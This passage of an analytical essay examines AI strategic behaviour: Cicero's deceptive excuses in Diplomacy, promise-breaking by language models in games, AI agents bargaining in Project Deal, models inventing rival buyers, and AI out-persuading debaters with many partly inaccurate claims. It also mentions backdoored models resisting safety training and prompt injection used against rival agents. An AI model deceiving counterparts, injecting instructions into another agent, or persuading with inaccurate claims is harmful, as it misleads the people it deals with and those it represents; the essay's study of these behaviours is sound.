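An honest message to France in the meantime would give the attack away, so the filter blocks it. Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert who learned from Diplodocus, also worked on Cicero, and told Dharna and colleagues that it generally stopped messaging players once it planned to betray them. If it was still trying to work with a player it had just annoyed, it would often begin the next turn with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often forgave it and carried on, with Cicero now in a better position, as long as it didn't use the excuse on the same person repeatedly.

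Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked up this excuse from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The honesty controls did not catch it because they compared messages with planned moves, and the excuse was about the past. The filter had withheld the truth because the other player's ignorance was worth points, so the silence was closer to Ruth parking over the oil stain than to her forgetting to mention it.

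Meta's description was therefore accurate in a narrow sense. Experts rated Cicero's messages in 126 test situations and judged 93% to be consistent with its plan, even before filtering. But Cicero could be honest about its next move and still mislead people in many other ways, some of which it used.

### Whether Cicero won by talking

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of Cicero's success came from its social skill. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time the humans knew that a machine was playing. They entered their intended moves before each round of talks, so the researchers could count a suggestion as persuasive if the listener dropped an earlier plan to follow it. The researchers counted a commitment as broken if a player's orders contradicted what that player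 had agreed to do. The humans also marked their own lies and any messages they received that they suspected were lies.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. It also finished with more supply centres than the humans, on average, whichever power it played. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 and the humans averaged 1.0.

| | Cicero | Humans |
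|---|---|---|
| Messages to humans that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts to persuade humans that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that humans suspected of being lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Lies that humans told them, as a share of all human messages | 3.7% | 0.6% |

The safest conclusion is that Cicero broke commitments about as often as the people it played against. It looks twice as honest as them in the first row, but it also sent about twice as many messages. Counting commitments to both humans and machines, each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 per game and each human about 1.4. Only about half of the broken commitments that the researchers' software flagged were real.

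People still suspected the AI more, but their suspicions were unreliable. Of the 162 messages from other humans that they marked as lies, only five were, and they missed the other 40 lies that humans told them. Knowing that a machine was present may have been enough to make them wary.

Players also lied to Cicero more than to each other. The last row exaggerates the difference, because humans sent over twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. About 5.3% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied more freely to Cicero because they thought it would not hold a grudge. This is a small example of Strawson's objective attitude, since people had fewer scruples about lying when they didn't expect resentment.

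Cicero seems to have won mainly by calculating moves better than people did. It persuaded people only half as often as human players did. In a separate experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other, with three of the seven copies in each game able to send messages. The most useful kind of message added only about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8.

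These games had no human players. People might gang up on a neighbour that never replies, so conversation may have helped Cicero more against them, if only by making it seem cooperative. But Cicero is weak evidence that machines can outmanoeuvre people by talking. It was excellent at predicting what opponents would do and moving accordingly, which is part of social strategy, but ordinary players were better at communicating.

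### Language models that nobody trained for the game

Cicero's language model was small and specialised, but by 2025 general language models could play the full game without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, then let them negotiate. To measure reliability, the researchers had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out a model's promises and another check them against its next orders. Of the four models they examined this way, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises, 35.2% on average, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 broke the most, 51.2%. The models broke 10–30% of their promises to stay out of someone's way, but 60–78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit.

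These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, most of which promised nothing. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The models gave illegal orders 6% to 14% of the time and had particular trouble with support orders, so an ally might go without support because the model got the order wrong. The sample was also small, at eight games per model, and included no human players.

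Duffy and colleagues also had models try to win over players who were all hostile to them. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasons or appeals to fairness. But every listener was a copy of one small model, Mistral Small, so the result may have more to do with that model's gullibility than with whether lying works in general.

Simpler games make it easier to tell an insincere promise from one that was later abandoned. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five AI agents play six such games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move, and then made its actual move. The researchers counted a deception as premeditated if the agent had already written in its plan that the announcement would be false.

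The same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time, and had nearly always planned to. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so there is much less to gain by misleading the others. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 15.3% there, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement. But Claude broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody agrees to make a sacrifice.

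Some models also changed with experience. Every copy of Claude broke its announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did in the second, after seeing the results. A high rate of promise-breaking is also not always a sign of exploitation. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

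### Whether betrayal learned in play carries over

Researchers from Park's team argued in The Conversation that capabilities developed for games like Diplomacy can contribute to deceptive products, and that it is short-sighted to see such games as a harmless place to develop them. People might reuse the methods, or a model trained to betray in games might start to do so elsewhere.

The methods can be reused. Cicero could hardly defraud anyone, since it planned only orders for armies and fleets, but Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the same technique, steering a language model with a plan, could be used to teach someone a skill or to cheat them of their money. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) argues that a game character that wins a player's trust works in much the same way as a chatbot that steals identities. The paper proposes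 four levels of safeguards for research on deception, modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle germs. Deception in a bounded game whose players have agreed to it would need only modest precautions. At the two highest levels, researchers who built a deceptive ability would also have to build ways of detecting it.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) used the part of Cicero that estimates the value of moves to detect proposals likely to be deceptive. The argument about reuse is also weaker now, because fraudsters have little need for a system like Cicero when general language models can lie well enough without training on Diplomacy.

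The worry about habits is harder to assess. A general model rewarded for betraying allies in thousands of games might learn to betray whenever doing so helps it, not only in Diplomacy. Cicero's record can't settle this, because it only played Diplomacy. The results from Shi and colleagues suggest that models respond to each game's incentives and have no fixed level of honesty. This is only partly reassuring, since many situations outside games also reward deception. The study also didn't train models to betray and then test them in other settings, which would settle the question.

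Starace and colleagues describe work by Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained models to deceive in response to a trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a habit of betrayal did spread from games, it might also be hard to remove.

People mostly keep betrayal inside the game, though not always. In *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, someone who had played twice recalled that one of the games caused distrust among the players outside it. But people already know what a game is when they start playing, and they have years of friendship and ordinary promises to return to. A model can learn where the game stops only from its training, so training it to betray seems a needless risk unless its developers also test how it behaves outside the game.

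### Whether an honest strategist can win

If honesty also won games, nobody would need to train machines to betray. Cicero's record is some evidence that it does, since Cicero beat most people without breaking more promises than they did. But it also had a large tactical advantage, and might have won more by lying skilfully.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) compared agents that differed in honesty but shared the same skill at choosing moves. The agents negotiated through formal contracts about their next moves rather than through conversation. Agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. When the contracts were no longer binding, agents that broke them won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them.

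The researchers then made the other agents retaliate against anyone who broke a contract. Simple contract-breakers now won less often than agents that kept their word. A more sophisticated contract-breaker that adapted to the threat of retaliation did best by breaking contracts very rarely, and kept only a slight advantage. But retaliating put agents at a disadvantage, so those that went on learning had some incentive to stop.

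An honest player can therefore win by being much better at tactics, or come close to the best result if others reliably punish dishonesty, but otherwise loses. Zijlstra reasoned similarly about human players, arguing that each lie makes the next one less believable, so a good player lies sparingly. Cicero could not reason this way because it did not model how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its limited honesty came from its designers' restrictions.

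Punishment also depends on detecting betrayal, which Diplomacy makes unusually easy. When the orders appear, France can see that Germany has attacked London, and it will be dealing with Germany again next turn. Daniel, by contrast, may never find out whether another buyer was really coming at four. If people punish a skilled machine only for visibly broken promises, it has an incentive to promise less and mislead them in ways they are less likely to notice, such as staying silent at the right moment or pretending to have missed a message and apologising for it.

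## A marketplace run by AI negotiators: fairness between unequal agents

Libratus and Cicero played for themselves, but AI agents can also bargain on behalf of people. Walmart already uses agents made by Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). If both parties to a sale send an agent, neither has to be good at haggling. But if one agent is better, its owner gets more of the surplus just for having chosen, or been able to afford, the better product.

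### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office used copies of its model, Claude, to buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the office's messaging system without consulting the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already had. The volunteers then swapped the goods.

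Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time with the same people and goods, but the deals in them did not count. Every agent in the real market and one of the others used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The participants did not know about this until they had answered a survey about the results.

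The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are noticeable. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

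When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 difference probably overstates the disadvantage of having Haiku, because the two averages cover different goods. In a like-for-like comparison, the disadvantage for a buyer is $2.45.

Participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the outcome with Opus and 11 the outcome with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Participants may have cared more about which items they ended up with than about two or three dollars. A second-hand bike also has no obvious right price, so both $38 and $65 can look fair.

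Some people told their agents to bargain hard, which made no detectable difference. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Those sellers did get about $6 more for their goods, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could be chance. This adjustment may be too strict, since asking for more is itself a way of bargaining hard.

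The experiment was small, and its participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents. They were trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he did not want to seem like a haggler. Strangers might bargain differently. Haiku also never ran in the real market, so nobody lost money by having it as their agent.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, again found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

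### How the surplus turns into an arms race

Suppose Ruth would accept as little as $30 for an old bicycle and Daniel would pay up to $70. The surplus is $40, and a price of $50 gives each of them $20. The economist Barry Nalebuff defends this equal split by pointing out that the surplus disappears if either of them walks away, so they are equally necessary to it. Others would give more to whoever is poorer, or to Ruth if she spent a weekend repairing the brakes. But if neither has a special claim, an equal split is a natural place to start.

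Now suppose a better agent costs $5 and moves the price by $10 in its owner's favour, unless the other side has one too. If only Ruth buys it, the price rises to $60. She gets $30 of the surplus, less the $5 for the agent, and Daniel gets $10. If Daniel then buys one, the price returns to $50.

| | Daniel keeps his basic agent | Daniel upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth keeps her basic agent | Ruth $20, Daniel $20 | Ruth $10, Daniel $25 |
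| Ruth upgrades | Ruth $25, Daniel $10 | Ruth $15, Daniel $15 |

Upgrading makes each of them $5 better off whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, each ends up with $15 instead of $20. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, if a better agent costs *c* and shifts the price by *s* in its owner's favour, each side gains *s* − *c* by upgrading. Both therefore upgrade whenever *c* is less than *s*, and together they lose 2*c*. Ruth and Daniel's $10 goes to whoever sells the agents, and the price they agree on is the same as if neither had upgraded.

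How serious this is depends mostly on the price of a good agent. If competition between AI companies brings it down to a few cents per deal, Ruth and Daniel lose almost nothing by racing. If one company has a clear lead, it can charge nearly as much as the advantage is worth, and people who can't pay are left with the $10 outcome in the table.

Better agents might also increase the surplus, and the arms race is wasteful only when they are better at winning a share of it than at increasing it. Suppose Daniel would pay $18 extra for delivery, which would cost Ruth $6 in petrol and time, and only the better agents ask about it. That adds $12 to the surplus, so after paying for their agents Ruth and Daniel get $21 each, slightly more than at first.

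### Whether AI out-bargains people

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5 against students at an elite American business school who were finishing a negotiation course. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. Every student played the seller, so the role could explain part of GPT-5's advantage. When they negotiated a job offer with seven issues, including salary, start date and location, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half. The students had just been coached on this kind of problem, while GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan and track the other side's preferences.

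The researchers also measured how much value the two sides created together in a similar job negotiation. Pairs of students scored 0.87 on average, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.96. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80, significantly worse than the students, though the planning software closed the gap. So the stronger agent in Project Deal was not an especially strong negotiator by human standards.

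Models from 2024 did about as well as people, or worse. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the version with three kinds of chip, groups of AI agents achieved 62% of the best possible surplus and groups of people 59%. People and AI agents never played each other, so the study did not test whether AI could outmanoeuvre people. People proposed trades that looked fair but that others often turned down, while OpenAI's GPT-4o made cautious proposals that gave a lot away and that its copies usually accepted. A program written for the game did best, with up to 80%, by making greedy proposals, even though they were often refused.

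In *LLM Rationalis* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), copies of four small OpenAI models haggled with each other over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in the same situation typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire $10,000 difference, and some of the sellers revealed the lowest price they would take.

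People can also beat an AI agent when they have more freedom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. GPT-5's opponents had six rounds of messages to agree on a price, whereas a newsroom full of people could try anything that might work. No experiment here has tested how well the strongest agents of late 2026 would cope with opponents like that.

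### What makes one agent stronger than another

Liang and Xu found it only partly true that agents can be ranked from weak to strong and that the stronger one always wins, as Project Deal might suggest. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. In each one, a buyer who privately knew how strong demand was negotiated with a supplier over a quantity and a payment.

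More capable models were more reliable. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6% and the strongest group never. But who got the surplus depended more on which company had made the model than on its capability. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model, though highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' models. Both models in Project Deal came from the same company, so the experiment could not have revealed differences like these.

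Instructions mattered too, if they concerned patience. The standard economic explanation is a model Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. In it, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value to them with each refusal. If a dollar in the next round is worth *δ*₁ dollars now to the first proposer and *δ*₂ to the other person, the first proposer's share is (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂). If both values are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. If the other person is less patient, with *δ*₂ at 0.8, the first proposer gets about 71%, because the other person would rather accept a poor offer than wait.

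An agent's patience does not have to match its owner's. Someone who needs a car by Monday can tell an agent to bargain as if it had all year. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience announced to the agents accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how they divided the surplus. This may be why aggressive instructions had so little effect in Project Deal. They may mostly change an agent's tone, whereas the patience it is told to have changes which offers it should accept.

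If everyone does this, deals take longer. The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and under the game's rules this delay reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34% of the best possible total. Liang and Xu regard those rules as a stress test. Two machines can exchange three offers in seconds, so the real loss from waiting would usually be much smaller.

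A friendly tone can help as well. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents achieved better results, while aggressive ones sometimes got strong terms but more often failed to reach any deal. Many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Warmth may be less useful when price is the only issue. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an earlier study in which warmth made people's results worse in such bargaining.

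Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales and searching for the combination that gets the best results. They point out that an agent, unlike a person, can stay warm however hostile its opponent is. This is the clearest case so far of what Habermas's followers might fear, since the agent is friendly only because friendliness gets better results. That is fairly harmless between two agents, but a person negotiating with one could reasonably feel cheated, because warmth from a human seller is at least some evidence of goodwill.

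Another tactic in the competition was prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains text that the other mistakes for an instruction and obeys. MIT Sloan lists this among the highly effective strategies. An agent that wins this way has neither persuaded nor bluffed, and what it does to the other agent's owner is closer to theft than to bargaining.

### Whether business is like poker

A defender of tough AI agents could say that everyone in a market knows the rules. Albert Carr made the classic version of this argument in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968). He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing, and argued that business has different ethics from private life. In his view, executives who exaggerate or conceal facts within the law are playing well, and a false statement stops being a lie once everyone understands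 that nobody expects the truth.

Critics replied that business lacks the features that make bluffing acceptable in poker. Poker players choose to sit down and can leave, but most people have to earn a living, rent a home and buy things. Poker has written rules that every player knows, while customers often can't tell which of a seller's statements are part of the game. Poker losses fall mainly on the players, but business, as the business ethicist Daryl Koehn stressed in 1997, affects many people who never agreed to play.

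These replies defeat Carr's general claim, but not a narrower one about negotiators who misstate their limits and expect each other to do so. Carson defines lying in a way that excludes what these negotiators do, and also thinks it is generally acceptable. Similarly, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but do not ordinarily treat a statement about the settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact.

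Two AI agents might satisfy this condition better than most people do. If both discount every "final offer", neither forms a false belief about the other's limit. A false claim about the goods or about another buyer is different because, if true, it would be a reason to pay more. Carr's poker player bluffs about a hand that everyone knows is hidden, whereas a seller who invents a rival buyer is more like a player who lies about how much money is in the pot.

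Language models make false claims in negotiations. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other, the lie rate was 39.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 11.3% for xAI's Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the surplus. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50.4% in those negotiations, compared with 23.3% when there were several issues. The researchers suggest that haggling over price relies on claims nobody can check, such as those about costs, urgency and quotes from elsewhere. Lying about these things goes well beyond misstating one's limit, so even the narrower version of Carr's argument does not excuse it.

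People lie in negotiations too. In the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied, human negotiators invented an outside offer 3% of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so 7% of the time. Both figures are low, and the difference may not mean much. But a popular agent with this habit would repeat the lie in millions of negotiations, far more than one person could conduct.

### Lying through an agent

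Delegating a negotiation may also make people more willing to deceive. Jonathan Mell and colleagues at the University of Southern California asked 741 people to imagine negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car, either themselves or through a bot they programmed. *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics* (Young, 2020) reports that people with a bot endorsed deceptive tactics more, such as showing anger just to extract concessions. This was particularly true of less experienced negotiators, who are also the people most likely to want an agent.

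The participants were answering a questionnaire about an imaginary negotiation, and fake anger is a fairly mild deception. The study also predates agents that can hold a real conversation. Still, it is plausible that people deceive more readily at a distance. Daniel might be embarrassed to feign disgust at Ruth's bicycle to her face, but he could easily tick a box marked "express dissatisfaction".

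In another of Mell's experiments, 190 people negotiated for ten minutes with a bot that never deceived them. Those who faced a tough, competitive bot became more willing to use deception next time, while those who faced a consensus-seeking bot became less willing. Honest agents might therefore make a market more honest, but ruthless ones could start a second arms race, in deception. This race could be worse than the one over prices, because once buyers stop believing sellers, even Ruth's genuine service records would help her less.

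Mell and colleagues concluded that designers should make bots more deceptive when they face tough opponents, because users would otherwise be dissatisfied. Customer satisfaction is a poor reason to build something that deceives other people, just as it is a poor reason for an accountant to hide a client's income. But the recommendation shows the commercial pressure that a company with scrupulously honest agents would face.

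Everyone involved can also easily avoid responsibility. Ruth asks her agent to get the best price it can, and it falsely tells Daniel's agent that another buyer is coming at four. Ruth has told no lie, the agent may not have intentions, and the company that made it never mentioned rival buyers. Daniel has still paid more because of a falsehood. If Ruth had hired a human salesman known for inventing buyers, she would share the blame when he did it. The same should apply to anyone who uses an agent knowing that it lies about a third of the time, and even more to the company that sells it.

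### Losses that nobody notices

Suppose that both agents are honest, and Daniel pays $60 instead of $50 because Ruth's agent is the better negotiator. He is happy with the bicycle and never finds out that he could have paid less. People can suffer losses without noticing them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that someone whose friends secretly despise him is unfortunate even if he never learns of it. Daniel's loss is much more ordinary. He has $10 less to spend, whether or not he knows why.

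That does not mean anyone wronged Daniel. A butcher whose scales read 5% too high wrongs every customer, even those who never check, because customers are entitled to accurate scales. Daniel had no such right to a price of $50. He agreed to pay $60, which was less than the bicycle was worth to him, and Ruth broke no rule by having a better agent, just as hiring a better lawyer breaks no rule.

A deal can be unfair even if both sides gain from it. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard philosophical study of exploitation, held that people can exploit someone by taking too much from a deal that benefits everyone involved. He considered a price fair if it was roughly what informed people would pay in a competitive market. The sale of a lab-grown ruby in Project Deal comes close to such a test. An Opus agent asked $60 for it, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. When Haiku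 sold the same ruby, it asked $40 and got $35. The competitive price was apparently above $60, so by Wertheimer's standard $35 was too little. But the buyer only haggled a little with an agent that had already asked for too little, which seems far from exploitation.

The company supplying the agents bears more responsibility. Daniel can accept the risk of a worse deal if he knows that his agent is the cheap one. If the company lets him think his agent is as good as any other, it hides what he needs to know to make that choice. In Project Deal, the secrecy was part of a study and cost nobody anything. In a real market, the same secrecy would resemble hiding that an online poker player is a bot.

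Ignorance also stops people from protecting themselves. Customers who notice that they are overpaying complain or switch to another product, much as Diplomacy players retaliate against someone who breaks an agreement. Haiku's users rated their deals as highly as other users rated theirs, and gave no sign that they would complain or switch.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes simulated sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally strong. A household that buys $20,000 of goods a year this way would lose about $400. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit, which could ruin a small supplier that deals with much larger companies.

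### Whether agents help people who bargain badly

People who hate haggling have the most to gain from AI agents. GPT-5 did well against business students who had a term of training, so it would probably get Daniel a better price than he could get himself. Agents also make more deals worth the trouble. Hardly anyone would spend an evening negotiating over a $12 item, but the agents in Project Deal traded nearly 200 items at a median price of about $12. Afterwards, 46% of the participants surveyed said they would pay for such a service. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, who study the economics of AI agents, expect them to greatly reduce the cost of finding and making deals, and point out that users will often accept a somewhat worse decision in return for less effort.

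An agent can only pursue the preferences it has information about. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, agents correctly predicted 61% of the time which of two books their owner would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about people. Some agents also fail to act on the information they have. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent committed to $900. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers behind that work, would not trust an AI agent to negotiate a car purchase.

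It is also unclear whether agents narrow the gap between good and bad negotiators. Anthropic's results suggest they might, because how people instructed their agents made little difference. But Liang and Xu cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which everyone used the same model and wrote their own instructions, and differences between people grew. If that is typical, people who bargain well will also instruct their agents well, and Daniel will be no better off relative to Ruth than before. Training agents to ask better questions would help him more than making them tougher.

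### What equal access would cure

Suppose a government or charity gave everyone the same excellent agent for free. In the bicycle example, Ruth and Daniel would both return to $20, and nobody would be stuck at $10 for lack of money. This would end the arms race over quality and the unnoticed losses of people with worse agents.

Equally capable agents would not give people equal bargaining positions. A landlord with ten applicants can easily refuse any of them, but an applicant who has to move out by Friday can't refuse much, however good her agent is. Human customs sometimes soften this kind of inequality. The people in the house sale split the difference, and the people who traded chips proposed deals that looked fair. If the landlord's agent is told only to maximise the rent, it has no reason to follow such customs, and the landlord doesn't have to face the applicant when it ignores them.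 Owners could tell their agents to be fair, as some volunteers in Project Deal did, but those volunteers were dealing with colleagues they would see the next morning.

Both sides could instead use a single agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users with everyday tasks such as a joint food order, and found that the groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. These groups were sharing resources rather than haggling over a price, but the idea could apply to a sale. A shared agent that knew both limits could immediately propose $50 for the bicycle, acting as a mediator rather than a negotiator. But Ruth and Daniel would have to tell it their true limits, and each could gain by lying.

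Buyers and sellers who used the same model would also have to trust how its maker had trained it. Two copies of a model are equally matched, yet in Liang and Xu's negotiations between such copies, buyers got 40% of the surplus with one company's models and 70% with another's. If one company's model bargained for both sides in most sales, its training could move money from sellers to buyers, or from buyers to sellers, across a whole economy, possibly without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

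## Champion debaters and professional fundraisers: persuasion by weight of information

Bluffing and haggling set one person's interests against another's. Persuading someone with facts and reasons seems much more innocent, because the listener can weigh the reasons and reject them. If any part of social strategy is harmless for AI to master, it should be this one.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners, AI was more persuasive than every group. This seems to have been mainly because it could supply far more information in the same conversation, and listeners could hardly tell which of it was true.

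### Beating champion debaters

In the first three experiments, listeners rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in average agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who had a neutral conversation. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

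The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as they could. They found the best amateurs by running a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, who persuade people for a living, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

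| Persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI therefore moved people by about 13 points. Of listeners who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who took part as persuaders in the first two experiments, and none was as large as AI's.

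The debaters never argued against AI, though. Each side talked to its own listeners, who were not trying to win anything. The experiments show that AI persuades people better than champions do, but not that it would beat a champion in front of the same audience or that it can persuade someone determined to resist.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the same analysis of their first attempt.

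Poker professionals gained more from studying solvers, whose choices a person can memorise. Much of the AI's advantage in these conversations came from its writing speed, which debaters cannot match through coaching.

### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. The second experiment added a version of the AI that had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

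The researchers also used an automated system to pick out each checkable factual claim and look it up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. Slowing the AI down also lowered listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about seven.

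This is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but other findings suggest it is not the whole explanation. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims, so they were probably making four or five claims per conversation. They still did as well as the restricted AI, which made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they did something else well. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, also found that much shorter replies, with about a third fewer claims, worked roughly as well as long ones. But an AI told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument did much worse. Facts seem to be essential, at least on that subject, but extra facts may add less and less.

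Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners' sense of having learned a lot. Listeners also rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Greenberg's *AI Accuracy Drops When It Gets More Persuasive* describes an earlier study of 19 models and 700 political issues, in which models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers didn't need to tell a model to lie in either study, because a model that has to produce many facts quickly can get more of them wrong.

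### Raising money for Save the Children

People can change their rating of a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Each listener's persuader was either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

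The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with a neutral conversation, and Claude raised it by 21.3p. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its lead came from donors giving more. People who talked to Claude also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so they don't seem to have felt pressured by a list of statistics.

The canvassers were probably not at their best, because they normally raise money by talking to people and here they had to type. Participants were also giving away part of a bonus they had just received, which is easier than setting up a monthly payment. Even so, the result is large enough to matter to a charity's finances.

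### What was left after ten months

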